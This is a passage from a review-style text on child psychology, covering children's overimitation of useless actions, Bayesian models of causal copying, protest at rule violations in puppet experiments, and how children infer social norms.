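This result is hard to reconcile with the causal account. If children had automatically registered the useless step as necessary, they should have done it when looking for a puzzle piece too. They had never seen anyone turn over the cup without first doing the useless action, so they must have separated the two steps themselves.

A second experiment repeated the comparison with a puppet that always left out the useless action. When the puppet had said it would dax, seven of 15 children protested at least once. When it had said it would not dax but collect a piece, two of 15 did. The numbers of children who protested after the puppet had succeeded were six and one, respectively.

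Other researchers describe the same contrast as two stances. A child taking an instrumental stance looks for the physical link between an action and its result and feels free to improve on the method. A child taking a ritual stance assumes the link is a matter of custom and copies closely. Herrmann, Legare, Harris and Whitehouse reported in 2013 that cues to a ritual stance led children to copy more faithfully and to explain their actions more often by convention. Clegg and Legare found a similar effect on copying in 2016, using a necklace-making task. Keupp and colleagues differ from these researchers mainly in emphasis. They also say that children decide what an action is for before deciding how much of it to copy.

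Children also weigh a convention against the damage that following it would do. In a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, the useless action sometimes destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. Children copied the action less often when it was destructive than when it was harmless, and they criticised a puppet less for leaving it out. They still copied the destructive action more when the adult had presented the activity as a convention than when she had presented it as a means to an end.

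### Copying as a statistical inference

In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* (2011), Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues used a Bayesian model to quantify how strongly a child ought to believe that a step matters after seeing it, which the box experiments leave vague. The model calculates how a rational learner would combine earlier expectations with new evidence.

Suppose that someone squeezes a toy, knocks on it and pulls its handle, and it plays music. Call the three actions A, B and C. The music may need all three, or only B followed by C, or only C. The model considers each of these endings as a possible cause, and also combinations of them, because there may be more than one way to start the music. Each combination is a hypothesis, *h*. Given the demonstrations *d*, Bayes' rule is

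p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is how plausible the learner found the hypothesis beforehand, and p(d | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits everything she saw and 0 if it doesn't.

In a second demonstration, a different action D comes before B and C. If DBC produces no music, only ABC can be the cause, and the learner should copy all three actions. If DBC does produce music, BC or C alone might be enough. In that case, 13 of the 15 possible combinations of the four candidate causes (ABC, DBC, BC and C) fit both demonstrations. If the learner found all 15 equally plausible beforehand, and picks at random among the causes in each remaining combination, she has a 21% chance of performing ABC, the same for DBC, and just under 29% each for BC and C.

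Buchsbaum and colleagues add two competing expectations. Children tend to assume that an effect has few causes, which favours a step common to all the successful demonstrations. They also assume that adults don't waste effort, which favours longer sequences. With one setting of these expectations, the learner is most likely to perform BC, a sequence nobody has shown her on its own. Its probability rises to 34%, compared with 28% each for ABC and DBC and only 9% for C.

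Buchsbaum and colleagues tried this with 81 preschoolers and toys that seemed to play music. The experimenter said that she didn't know how the toy worked and tried five sequences of three actions. In one group only ABC worked. In another, every sequence that ended in BC worked and the others failed. In the last, all of them worked, and all ended in C. Each group had 27 children, and the first thing they did was:

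| Sequences that worked | All three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ABC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All ending in BC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| All ending in C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

When the evidence gave children reason to shorten the sequence, they did, and they left out the right actions. Copying everything was also reasonable for the children in the first group who did so. They had never seen BC without A before it, so A might well have been necessary.

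In a second experiment, all the children saw the same sequences, but the adult was either someone who knew as little about the toy as before or a teacher who knew how it worked. Children copied the full sequence more often from the teacher. A teacher who knows that two steps are enough would presumably not show three, so including a third is evidence that the step matters. Flynn and Smith's results with adults fit this explanation well.

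The model shows that copying too much can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about causes. But the children could not see how the toys worked, so some of their copying would not count as overimitation in the strict sense. The model covers only what makes the music play, so it does not explain why a child would protest when a puppet gets music with fewer steps.

### Four tests of one copied tap

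Suppose an adult taps the lid of a clear box, opens the door and takes out a sticker, and a girl copies both the tapping and the opening. Four of the tests above can help determine why she tapped.

| Test | She thinks the tap opens the box | She wants to be like the adult | She thinks the tap is part of the activity | What children did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult has already tapped | She skips it: **held** | She taps anyway: **failed** | She skips it if one tap is enough for the activity: **held, with that assumption** | Usually skipped it |
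| Someone asks whether the tap is necessary | Yes: **failed** | No: **held** | Not for getting the sticker: **held** | Most did not call it necessary |
| A puppet gets the sticker without tapping | No protest: **failed** | No protest: **failed** | Protest: **held** | Many protested, even after it succeeded |
| The tap would break something valuable | She taps if she wants the sticker: **failed** | It depends on whether the adult would mind: **unclear** | She weighs the custom against the damage: **held** | Copied less, but more when it was a convention |

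The normative explanation fits the results of the four tests best, partly because it is flexible. If the rule were that every player must tap for herself, the same explanation would predict that the girl taps again after the adult. Its defenders also devised all four tests, which used different children and different objects.

The last test is only weak evidence against the causal account, because a girl who thinks that the tap opens the box might still decide that a sticker isn't worth breaking something for. The protest after success is much harder for that account to explain. Supporters of the affiliation account could explain the protest by adding that children expect everyone else to be like the adult too. In 2013 Keupp and colleagues dismissed this as an ad hoc assumption. In 2015 Keupp and colleagues conceded that their data could not settle whether affiliation or norms explained the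 results, because a child who wants to please an adult may also pay attention to whether the adult wants her to dax or to find a puzzle piece. They proposed a test in which the two motives conflict because the activity calls for the full sequence but the person the child wants to please skips the unnecessary actions.

### Copying first and choosing later

Schleihauf and Hoehl's two-process account combines the explanations in sequence. Children first copy an adult's deliberate actions without asking what each step is for. Once they know another way to reach the goal, they think about the options, and social motives guide their choice only at this stage. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports an experiment in which preschoolers watched one person harm somebody and another help. One of the two then showed the children an inefficient way to get a reward out of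 a box, and the children copied the wrongdoer as much as the helper. After the other person showed them the efficient way, copying fell in both groups. It stayed above the level of children who had seen no demonstration only if the helper had shown the inefficient way.

This account reconciles some results that seem to conflict. Children who have seen only one method copy it even when they are alone, as in the experiments of Lyons and colleagues, while those who have seen two adjust to the people around them, as in Nielsen and Blank's study. Another result fits less well. The preschoolers tested by Speidel and colleagues already knew the short method but adopted the long one after watching a video, even though they had no one new to befriend. Saying that children begin by copying deliberate actions also partly restates what needs explaining, because they could do so on the assumption that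 the actions are causally necessary, on the assumption that the actions are how things ought to be done, or out of trust that adults know what they are doing.

All of these accounts also consider a child watching one person pursue one goal. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) examines activities that two people carry out together and argues that flexible imitation helps children look beyond each person's own goal and learn how the two contributions fit together. For instance, when one person holds a box steady so that another can open it, the holding may look pointless to a child who attends only to the holder. Whether a step seems unnecessary can therefore depend on whether the child sees it as one person's action or as part of a shared one.

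A more awkward problem is that nearly all children overimitate, but only about half protest when a puppet does not. Some of the others may be shy, but if children copied because they had learned a norm, those who copied most should also tend to protest most. Keupp and colleagues found no such correlation in 2015, though their groups of 15 were too small to rule one out. Alternatively, many children may copy the tap for some other reason, or for no particular reason, and some of them may conclude only afterwards that everyone has to do it that way.

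## Protest against rule violations in games

Copying alone cannot show that a child thinks other people have to do the same. Protest is better evidence, and much of that evidence comes from daxing and similar games. Critics of these experiments accept that three-year-olds often object, but dispute what the children are objecting to.

### Daxing at two and three

Rakoczy and colleagues tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres with daxing and three similar games. Max made a mistake in two of the four games but not in the other two. He acted twice in each game. An observer coded what the child did before, during and after each action, and the strongest reaction became the child's score for that game. A child who said "Take the stick!" and later "It does not go like this!" therefore counted once, as protesting normatively.

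Three-year-olds used normative protest significantly more often when Max had made a mistake. The averages appear only in a graph, which *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) reads as 0.8 to 1 out of a possible 2. That means they protested normatively in 40 to 50% of the games with a mistake. Two-year-olds showed no significant difference on this measure. When Rakoczy and colleagues also counted imperative protest, children protested more when Max made a mistake, and the two age groups no longer differed significantly. The younger children apparently noticed the mistakes too, but they tended to tell Max what to do rather than how the game is played.

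The second study used building blocks and a wall with holes. One block was half red and half blue and served as a die, and players could put a block through the wall only when the die came up blue. Three-year-olds again protested much more when Max built something after saying he would dax than after saying he would rather build. Two-year-olds found the die too complicated, so they got a version without it. They made too few normative protests to analyse, but they gave Max more orders when he had said he would dax.

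### The same action under different rules

Children who have learned a rule of a game, and not just that an action is bad, should object to the action only where the rule applies. In a 2009 study, Rakoczy and colleagues varied the location. Three-year-olds protested when someone used an object in the ordinary way where the game was played, with remarks such as "You are not allowed to clean here", but not when the person did so in the other location.

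Two-year-olds did not distinguish the two places, which weakens the case that they understand the rules of a game. In the 2008 games they succeeded in, Max always announced that he would dax and then did something else, so they may have been reacting to his failure to do what he had said. They may also have understood the rule but been unable to keep track of where it applied.

Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, tested three-year-olds with a pretend game. A child, an adult and a third player called Max drew with a pen. While Max was away, the adult and the child pretended that the pen was a toothbrush. When Max came back, the adult told him about the game. Max said either that he would play it or that he didn't like it and would prefer to draw, and then he drew with the pen. Children intervened in 44% of the trials when he had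 said he would play and in 2% when he had declined.

A second experiment with 24 other children used two pretend games, each with its own table and hat. A yellow stick was a toothbrush at the house of Bob the Builder and a carrot for the animals at the zoo. A puppet called Lola either put on the zookeeper's cap and brushed an animal's teeth with the stick, or put on the builder's helmet and brushed the teeth of Bob's dog. Children intervened in 40% of the trials at the zoo, where brushing broke a rule made only minutes earlier, and in 13% at Bob's house, where it was allowed.

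These percentages are not directly comparable with those for daxing, because Wyman and colleagues counted more kinds of reaction. A forceful "He's drawing!" and "This here is our toothpaste" both counted as interventions. Other researchers have counted tattling to the experimenter or showing the puppet what to do. Differences between conditions within a study are more informative than the rate in any one condition.

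### When the puppet has no choice

Adults blame people less for actions those people could not avoid. *Children protest moral and conventional violations more when they believe actions are freely chosen* (Josephs, Kushnir and colleagues, 2016) tested whether 48 American three- and four-year-olds do the same. A puppet called Bilbo put marbles into a marble run with a lever on each side. The marble left by one exit if he pulled both levers and by the other if he pulled one or none.

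Half of the children learned a sorting game in which red and yellow marbles belonged in boxes of the same colour. The others learned that some of the marbles belonged to Temo, who would be very sad to lose them, and that these marbles would disappear unless Bilbo pulled both levers. Bilbo sometimes did the right thing. Sometimes he pulled only one lever although he could have pulled both, and sometimes he pulled only one because his hands were tied together and he could not reach the other. Children protested in the following share of trials:

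| | Correct action | Mistake with tied hands | Mistake with free hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting game | 8% | 27% | 42% |
| Temo's marbles | 8% | 15% | 42% |

Children protested less in both versions when Bilbo's hands were tied. When he lost Temo's marbles because he could not reach the lever, any difference from their protest at a correct action was small enough to be due to chance. In the sorting game, they still objected fairly often. Josephs and colleagues suggest that moral criticism concerns the person, whereas criticism of a conventional mistake also concerns the result. For example, a pianist with a broken finger still plays the wrong notes, even though nobody would blame her.

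The reduction in the sorting game is less certain than the one for Temo's marbles. It was significant only because Josephs and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. Both reductions also have a more practical explanation. "Pull two levers!" counted as protest, and a child has little reason to say it to someone who can't do it.

In a Turkish study by Tunçgenç and colleagues, which Brandl and colleagues describe, two- and three-year-olds showed just as much normative protest when the puppet's hands were tied, though they offered more help than usual. The puppet tried twice to put the bat together, complained that it could not hold the stick, then lifted the board instead and announced "I daxed!" The children may have been objecting to that claim, since Bilbo made no such claim and got less protest when his hands were tied.

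### Protest at moral violations

Children also protest when nobody has taught them a rule. Vaish, Missana and Tomasello reported in 2011 that three-year-olds defended the property of a puppet who had left the room. As Brandl and colleagues describe the study, a child and two puppets each made a drawing. After one puppet left, the other said she did not like the absent puppet's picture and was going to tear it up, then tore it up. In the control condition, she said the same about a blank sheet of paper and tore that. Significantly more children protested when she destroyed the drawing.

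This experiment avoids some of the difficulties of the game experiments, because the puppet did what she had announced in both conditions and no adult had shown the children a correct way to treat drawings. But it cannot show that children understand conventions, because a child may object out of sympathy for the absent artist. Games have no victim, so they are a better test of whether children will defend a rule for its own sake.

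Moral and conventional protests also sound different. In the marble experiment, about half of the protests in the sorting game were explicit criticism or correction, compared with 13% of the protests about Temo's marbles. Josephs and colleagues point out that "Stop, don't hit him!" needs no explanation, whereas a person who breaks an arbitrary rule may need to hear what the rule is. A researcher who counted only normative words might therefore reach the implausible conclusion that children care more about sorting marbles than about someone losing their property.

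Game rules also differ from moral rules in whether a person can opt out. Max can avoid the rules of daxing by saying that he would rather build. Yucel et al. (2020) cite research by Josephs and Rakoczy in which children objected when someone tried to opt out of moral rules, but not when someone tried to opt out of conventional ones.

### From protest to a norm

Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) infer from the protests in games that children understand rules as binding on everyone who plays. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

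1. Children object more when a puppet's action is a mistake than when it does the same thing and the action is not a mistake.
2. They do so because the puppet has broken a rule of a game it has joined.
3. The mistake does not harm them, so they are not simply defending their own interests.
4. They learned the rule for their own play and now apply it to the puppet, so they think it binds anyone who plays.
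5. To think this, and to object when someone breaks the rule, is to understand a norm.

The evidence for the first step is good at age three. Much of it comes from studies by Rakoczy and his collaborators, with groups of about 24 children, but other researchers have found similar reactions. Casler, Terziyan and Greene reported in 2009 that toddlers object when a puppet uses a tool for the wrong purpose. Brandl and colleagues, who doubt the rest of the argument, repeated the mistake condition of daxing as a story with miniature puppets. Of their 32 children, aged three to five, 15 (47%) protested in normative words, which is close to the original rate. Two others protested imperatively and three gave hints of protest. Brandl and colleagues did not repeat the control condition, so they did not confirm that children protest less when there is no mistake.

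### Surprise

A child might object because Max says he is going to dax and then does something unexpected. Infants already show irritation at 16 months when an adult calls a common object by the wrong name, and three-year-olds correct false statements. A child who says "That's not daxing!" could likewise be correcting Max's statement.

Brandl and colleagues tested this with a toy street. A father doll explained the traffic lights to his children. Each child doll later said it would cross the road, then crossed at a green light, crossed at a red light, or turned around and walked across a yard although the light was green. The 37 children in the study were three to five years old, and nearly all of them answered questions about the traffic rules correctly. Only five commented when the doll crossed at red, one of them in normative words. Fifteen commented when it crossed the yard, six of them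 in normative words, such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!"

So children sometimes use normative language when someone fails to do what they announced. But the experiment does not show that children who protest in the daxing game are objecting only to that. The children may have ignored the red light because no toy car was coming, or because they had often seen adults do the same. As Brandl and colleagues acknowledge, they may also think that people ought to do what they say they will do, in which case walking across the yard broke a norm too.

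A mismatch between what Lola said and did can't explain the results at Bob's house and the zoo. She said only where she was going to play, not what she would do there, and children still objected more when she brushed teeth at the zoo. The 2009 study with two locations also had no such mismatch. Both studies therefore show that three-year-olds respond to more than someone failing to do what they announced.

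The game experiments do not rule out surprise altogether as an explanation for children's protests, because a child who has learned to feed carrots to the zoo animals probably expects Lola to do so as well. Rakoczy argues that surprise alone would not make a child criticise or correct anyone. This is plausible, since people don't usually tell unexpected guests that they were wrong to come, but it relies on what surprise normally leads to rather than on an experimental control. A control would need a puppet that departs from something everyone does but nobody has to do. If children objected much less to that than to an equally unexpected mistake, surprise would be a poor explanation. The game experiments do not include this comparison.

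### Wanting the game to go her way

Three-year-olds hardly objected when Max said he would rather build, which suggests that their protests against rule violations did not come simply from wanting to see the game again. But a child might want other people to play her way only when they have agreed to play with her, and Max's refusal would not test that.

Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello (2016), in *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition*, used a game in which protesting could hurt a child's own chances of winning. Three- and five-year-olds played against a puppet for stickers, which went to whoever built the higher tower of disks. Players could take one disk if they rolled a one and two if they rolled a two. The puppet sometimes followed this rule and sometimes took two disks after rolling a one. It sometimes put the disks on its own tower and sometimes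 helped the child by adding them to hers.

Children of both ages objected when the puppet followed the rules but helped them win, which a child who cared only about the stickers should not have done. The three-year-olds also objected when the puppet took too many disks and put them on the child's tower, but not when it cheated for its own benefit. If they were acting out of self-interest, they should have done the opposite. The result also does not quite fit the view that three-year-olds were defending the rule, because the puppet broke the same rule in both cases. Five-year-olds objected to both kinds of cheating.

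Many children, especially the younger ones, said nothing. The results are still the best evidence against the idea that children protest only to get what they want, because some protested against rule violations that would have helped them get stickers. Those children might have wanted a proper contest more than stickers, but wanting a proper contest already involves caring about how people are supposed to play.

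### Repeating the adult's words

The adult in the daxing game says "Oops! This is not how daxing goes!" when the board tips, and a few minutes later the child tells Max, "It does not go like this!" The child may have learned that this is what people say when a board tips. Rakoczy (2008) notes that the adult had explicitly introduced and explained the rules of these games.

The control condition in the first daxing study does not resolve this objection, because the adult does not say "Oops!" in that condition. The building-block game provides better evidence against it. The adult taught the same rules in both conditions and had earlier built with the blocks herself, so the children had not learned from her to complain about building. They had to work out that building was wrong for someone who had said he would dax.

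In Rakoczy's 2008 experiment with pretend games, the rules were only implicit in the play. Three-year-olds objected when a puppet pretended to eat an object everyone had agreed was a knife, but not when it pretended to eat the pretend carrot. They shouted, "No! That's our knife!" Children also object when someone breaks a rule they inferred from a single action, even if they heard no normative language. Some children probably borrow the adult's phrasing, but they can apply it to mistakes that no adult has pointed out.

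### Correcting an ignorant puppet

Max's mistakes in the warm-up may teach children that they are allowed to correct him and also that he is incompetent. If so, a child who says "It does not go like this!" would be giving him friendly advice.

Brinck (2015), in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*, makes the most developed case for this reading. She argues that breaking a constitutive rule differs from breaking a norm. A man who gets a teaching job with a forged diploma is not properly a teacher, even before the school finds out. A qualified teacher who hits the children is still a teacher but breaks the norms of the job. The philosopher J. L. Austin called these two kinds of failure "misfires" and "abuses".

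In football, "You can't do it like that!" can be an explanation or a reproach. If a player announces that he is going to score and then sits down behind the ball, another player may say it and show him how to score. If he pushes the goalkeeper over and kicks the ball into the net, the other player may say it to reproach him. Brinck thinks that Max resembles the player who sits down, so the children are explaining daxing to him. She observes that in the videos they first try to help and become angry only when Max keeps ignoring them.

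Brinck also objects to the coding. "It goes like this" describes a game and does not necessarily mean that anyone ought to play it that way. "Wrong" can mean mistaken or forbidden. She proposes calling the protests "informative" instead of "normative". She also proposes testing children with a puppet that daxes correctly but in an objectionable way, for example by frightening the other players.

Her distinction fits the building-block game well, since Max never starts daxing and so can't cheat at it. The game would have tested norm enforcement more closely if he had put a block through the wall after rolling red. In the contest for stickers, the puppet did something like this when it rolled a one and took two disks. It was still playing, and five-year-olds objected even when it cheated for its own benefit. Three-year-olds objected less consistently, so Brinck's reading remains a serious possibility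 for many of the youngest protesters.

A drawback of her proposed test is that children learn at home not to frighten people, so a protest against frightening play would show that they know a general moral rule, not that they have picked up a norm from a new game.

Two other findings suggest that children are not only helping, though neither clearly separates enforcing a rule from explaining it. In a 2013 study by Schmidt and colleagues, a puppet objected unfairly to someone who was playing a game correctly or using an object he was entitled to use. Three-year-olds defended the person, with remarks such as "Yes, you may play with it". He needed no instruction, but the children may have been correcting the puppet. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello reported in 2012 that children corrected members of their own group more than outsiders in games but not in practical tasks, where help would be most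 useful. Brinck replies that children are keener to explain a game to someone they expect to play with.

### Obeying an adult

A child who understands that Max has done wrong may think that he has disobeyed the adult rather than broken a shared norm. Brandl and colleagues noticed that many children in their replications of the daxing study first looked at the experimenter, as if waiting for her to deal with Max, and intervened only when she ignored them.

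In their survey of protest experiments, Brandl and colleagues list adult authority as a possible explanation for every game study, but not for the torn drawings or a 2011 experiment on property. In their own miniature version of daxing, a puppet taught the game to another puppet and then sat down facing away. Children protested about as often as in the original, which weakens that explanation somewhat. But an adult moved both puppets, and children may give a puppet that teaches a game the authority of a teacher.

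No control in the game experiments fully separates children who protest because an adult said so from children who protest because they think that is how people play the game. How much this matters depends on the definition of a norm. On Bicchieri's account, a person who understands a social norm must think that others expect people to follow it. A three-year-old who objects to Max may have no thoughts about what other people expect. Brandl and colleagues call such a protest a false positive, because it meets the criteria for normative protest but the child lacks the understanding it is supposed to reveal.

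A much looser definition would be too broad. If understanding a norm only meant distinguishing right from wrong in any sense, a baby who cries because her bottle is too hot would understand one. Brandl and colleagues conclude that protest can support the claim that a child understands norms but cannot establish it alone. They suggest looking at what children do before anyone breaks a rule. For example, a girl has an eight o'clock bedtime, and when her mother comes to turn off the light, the girl points at the clock to show that it is too early. She evidently thinks that the rule also limits what her mother may do, and her mother's authority cannot explain that.

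This suggestion is useful, but it sets a higher standard than step 5 of the argument requires. Adults also learn many norms from people in authority and enforce them without asking why they hold. A child who thinks that the adult decides how daxing goes can still think that everyone who daxes must do it that way. The game experiments support the conclusion that three-year-olds think the rule applies to everyone who daxes, but they do not show that the children think of it as belonging to a group.

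### Are puppets good enough?

All of these experiments use puppets, and children know that puppets are not people. In *Theory of puppets?*, Packer and Moreno-Dulcey (2022) question whether studies with puppets, toys and fictional characters are a valid way to learn how children understand other people in real life, including their rights and responsibilities. In *Theory of puppets or theory of mind?*, Wellman and Yu (2022) reply that Packer and Moreno-Dulcey have misunderstood how children think of puppets.

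*Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind* (Rakoczy, 2022), published in the same volume as the original critique, defends the method. Norm experiments need someone who will break a rule on cue but is not an adult authority. For ethical reasons, researchers usually can't train other children to do this, and robots are not yet responsive enough, so a hand puppet is the practical choice.

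His main argument is that people use their ordinary concepts when they pretend. Someone who counts three carrots on a screen knows the carrots aren't real, but she counts them as she would real ones. If another appears, she concludes there are four. Likewise, a child who tells Max he is daxing wrong knows Max is a puppet, but she is using her ordinary concept of doing something wrong.

Rakoczy admits that using a puppet makes a child's silence harder to interpret. The child may feel uncomfortable talking to a puppet, or may assume that the usual rules do not apply in a world where stuffed toys talk. The gap between two- and three-year-olds in the daxing study could therefore be partly due to a difference in how comfortable they were with the puppet, Max.

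He also accepts that puppets are less suitable for studying emotions and motives. A child who calmly touches a toy lion might still run from a real one. By the same reasoning, a child who readily scolds Max might hesitate to scold a bigger boy. Revencu and Csibra (2024) reviewed both sides in *Puppets as symbols in early development* and concluded that using puppets does not by itself invalidate results, but that researchers still need to explain how children interpret them.

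In *Children Overimitate Adults and Peers More Than Puppets* (2022), 72 German children aged about four and a half to six and a half copied useless actions slightly more often from people than from puppets. The experiment did not measure protest. Children also correct real peers who break the rules of a game, but the protest rates in puppet studies may not show how often they would confront another child.

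## How children generalize from one action to a rule

In most of the games above, an adult told the children that there was a right way to play. People rarely explain their customs so thoroughly. Suppose a girl visits a friend for the first time and sees the friend's father take off his shoes at the front door. He may have done so because his shoes were wet or because the household has a rule. A rule might cover only dirty shoes, all shoes, or slippers as well. It might apply to the family, to guests, or to everyone in every home. All of these possibilities fit the single action she saw.

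A child has to work out whether there is a rule, which features of the action it covers, whom it applies to, and where and when. She can get one of these right and another wrong. If she decides correctly that shoes come off at her friend's house, she may still be wrong to scold her grandmother for wearing shoes at home.

### Inferring that there is a rule

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed the verbal hints from daxing and three similar games. They tested 64 children around their third birthday. A man performed each action, using a suction cup to push the block in daxing, but he didn't name the activity or say how it should be done. The child then had a turn, and Max again did something different from the man.

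For half of the children, the man took the objects out of his own box and set to work as if he knew them well. For the others, he came across an unfamiliar box, said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged his way through the same action as if he were making it up. Schmidt and colleagues also varied whether he was showing the child something. He either sat at her table, used her name and looked her in the eye, or worked at another table as a stranger and looked at nobody. Each combination had 16 children, and the following numbers objected to Max at least once:

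| | Man seems to know the objects | Man seems to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| He addresses the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| He ignores the child | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

On average, children objected in 2.47 of the four games when the man seemed to know the objects and in 1.13 when he seemed to improvise. These figures include orders and gestures, such as handing Max the suction cup, as well as normative protest. Whether the man addressed the child made no difference.

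That last result counts against a prediction of "natural pedagogy", a theory by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. They hold that eye contact and hearing her own name prompt a child to take what follows as general knowledge rather than as a fact about one person on one occasion. Children in this experiment drew a general conclusion just as often from a stranger who ignored them.

Children also copied the man more faithfully when he seemed to know the objects, so they might simply have objected to anyone who acted differently from them. Schmidt and colleagues checked this by looking only at games in which the child had copied the whole action. Children objected in 70% of these games when the man had seemed to know the objects and in 42% when he had not. Copying did matter, though, since children protested in only one of the 20 cases in which they had copied nothing.

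When the man knew the objects, he acted more confidently, but they also seemed to belong to him, and he raised his index finger as he worked. A child might object to Max because owners decide how people use their things, or because a raised finger looks like instruction. The man's ease with the objects may also reflect only a personal habit. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children took his familiarity as a sign of a convention, but say that further research would have to confirm this.

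About half of the children who watched the man improvise objected to Max at least once, although nothing suggested that the action had been done before. Max's mistakes in the warm-up may have led them to watch for more. Schmidt and colleagues also considered the possibility that children start by assuming that most of what adults do follows a rule, and called such children "promiscuous normativists".

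In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested three-year-olds with adults who gave no sign of a norm in their words or behaviour. *Is the majority always right?* (Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan, 2023) describes how an adult took objects out of a rubbish bag and plainly made up something to do with them. The children still treated a single action as a rule and enforced it on others.

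Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, note that children in the 2016 research protested more if the original action had been intentional than if it had not. This suggests that they weren't simply objecting to any departure from what they had just seen. But surprise could still explain their protest, because a child has little reason to expect anyone to repeat an accident and may be less surprised when Max doesn't.

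### How teaching strengthens the inference

If children infer rules this easily, some of those rules will be wrong, so it matters how soon children give them up. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested this with 48 three-year-olds in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*. An adult performed two unfamiliar actions, either as a demonstration for the child or for herself at a separate table. In both cases she said what she was doing ("Now I'm daxing"). Five puppets then took turns, and each did it differently from the adult.

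Children objected to the first puppet about equally often in both conditions. With the second puppet, children who had seen a demonstration used normative protest in an average of 0.42 of the two games, compared with 0.13 for the others. Other forms of protest hardly differed, at 0.58 and 0.54. From the third puppet onwards, Butler and colleagues found no significant difference of any kind.

So being taught an action by an adult does not seem to make children more likely to see a rule in it, but may make them slower to abandon the rule when others ignore it. This would reconcile natural pedagogy with the 2011 experiment, which measured only whether children objected, not how long they kept objecting. The evidence is thin, though, because the averages at the second puppet amount to roughly ten normative protests compared with three. Butler and colleagues had predicted a difference at that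 point, which makes it more believable than if they had found it by searching through all five puppets.

They also explain why it would make sense for children to behave this way. A child who guesses that there is a rule and quickly drops the idea loses almost nothing, but one who keeps demanding that everyone follow a rule that doesn't exist may annoy people or lose playmates. It is therefore reasonable to guess freely but insist only when the evidence is better, and an adult's deliberate lesson is better evidence than a glimpse of a stranger at work.

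### From "they do" to "they should"

Children often treat a regularity as a norm. In 2017, Roberts, Ho and Gelman reported that children who heard how members of an invented group usually behave concluded that members should behave that way. Seeing the group together, hearing a label for it and hearing general statements about it all influenced this inference. Later research found the same tendency in children in China, so it isn't limited to children raised in the United States.

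How adults talk may be part of the explanation. When a father tells his daughter "we don't throw food" just after she has thrown some, the sentence is false as a description, so she has to understand it as a rule. "You do it like this" works similarly when "you" means people in general rather than the child. Orvell and colleagues reported in 2018 that young children connect this general "you" with norms. If adults regularly use descriptions to state rules, a child who hears "Hibbles eat these berries" about an imaginary people has some reason to suspect that Hibbles who eat other berries are doing something wrong.

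Li and colleagues tested whether such wording can make children give up something they want. They invited 104 American children aged about three and a half to help prepare a pretend tea party at Duke University. The children each got a blue sticker and heard that they were now part of the group ("We are Duke!"). They then said which plate, cup, tea and snack they wanted. Before taking each item, they saw what they believed was a live video call, in which either a woman or a six-year-old girl chose a less attractive option, such as asparagus instead of doughnuts.

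In two of the four choices, the person on the screen said, "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack", or the equivalent for another item. In the other two she said, "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack." Children switched from their own choice to hers 28% of the time when she described a custom and about 19% of the time when she described a preference. Only the 28% rate was higher than expected by chance.

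The difference appeared with both the woman and the girl, so children were not only deferring to a grown-up. But they may have deferred to the girl too, since she was nearly twice their age and an adult host repeated what each of them said. It is also unclear which words caused the difference, because "we", "always", "at Duke" and "this kind of" were all in one version and absent from the other.

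Li and colleagues also had the children watch a puppet that ignored the custom, and the children protested only 6% of the time. The tea party is therefore weaker evidence about social norms than about conformity. Hearing "We always use this kind" led some children to change what they did, but it rarely led them to protest when the puppet ignored the custom. They may have seen the custom as something a good member of the group would join in with, or they may have thought that using the wrong cup was too trivial to mention.

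### What the rule covers

Psychologists know less about which features of an action children think a rule covers, because the experimenter usually chooses which feature the puppet will change. When Max lifts the board instead of using the suction cup, a child may object to the missing tool, the tilted board or both. Her protest does not show whether she would also object if he used the tool with his left hand. Children seem to treat at least some details as optional, since most of those who turned the basket in Lyons, Young and Keil's cage changed the awkward grip they had seen.

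The 2023 experiment by Hardecker and colleagues comes closer to isolating one feature. They showed 180 children aged four and five a box with red, yellow and blue tubes on top, and videos of other children dropping balls into it. An experimenter said that everyone would get a surprise if they all put their ball into the correct colour. The children therefore knew that one colour was correct, but had to work out which.

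After watching three other children each drop a ball into the same tube, 78% of children chose that tube too. In a second group, who also saw a fourth child drop three balls into a different tube, only 38% followed the majority, while 48% followed the dissenter. Children in this second group also objected more when a puppet chose the majority's tube than when it chose the dissenter's. Hardecker and colleagues conclude that a dissenter weakens children's belief that the majority's way is the right one. For some children, the dissenter also seems to have replaced the majority as the authority, perhaps because choosing the same unusual tube three times in a row made him look as if he knew something.

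### A Bayesian example

A learner can work out how much a rule covers by watching what people correct. Suppose a girl starts at a new nursery and sees a teacher tell off a child for running in the corridor. The rule might be narrow (no running in the corridor) or wide (no running anywhere indoors). Both rules forbid what the child did, so both fit what the girl saw.

Suppose that the building has four areas, that children run equally often in each, and that teachers correct every violation. If the rule is narrow, every correction will happen in the corridor. If it is wide, only a quarter will. Suppose too that the girl starts out thinking the wide rule more likely, at 80% to 20%, because most indoor rules she knows apply to the whole building. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what she has seen. After *n* corrections, all of them in the corridor, the odds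 are

P(narrow) : P(wide) = 0.2 × 1ⁿ : 0.8 × (1/4)ⁿ

| Corrections seen, all in the corridor | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

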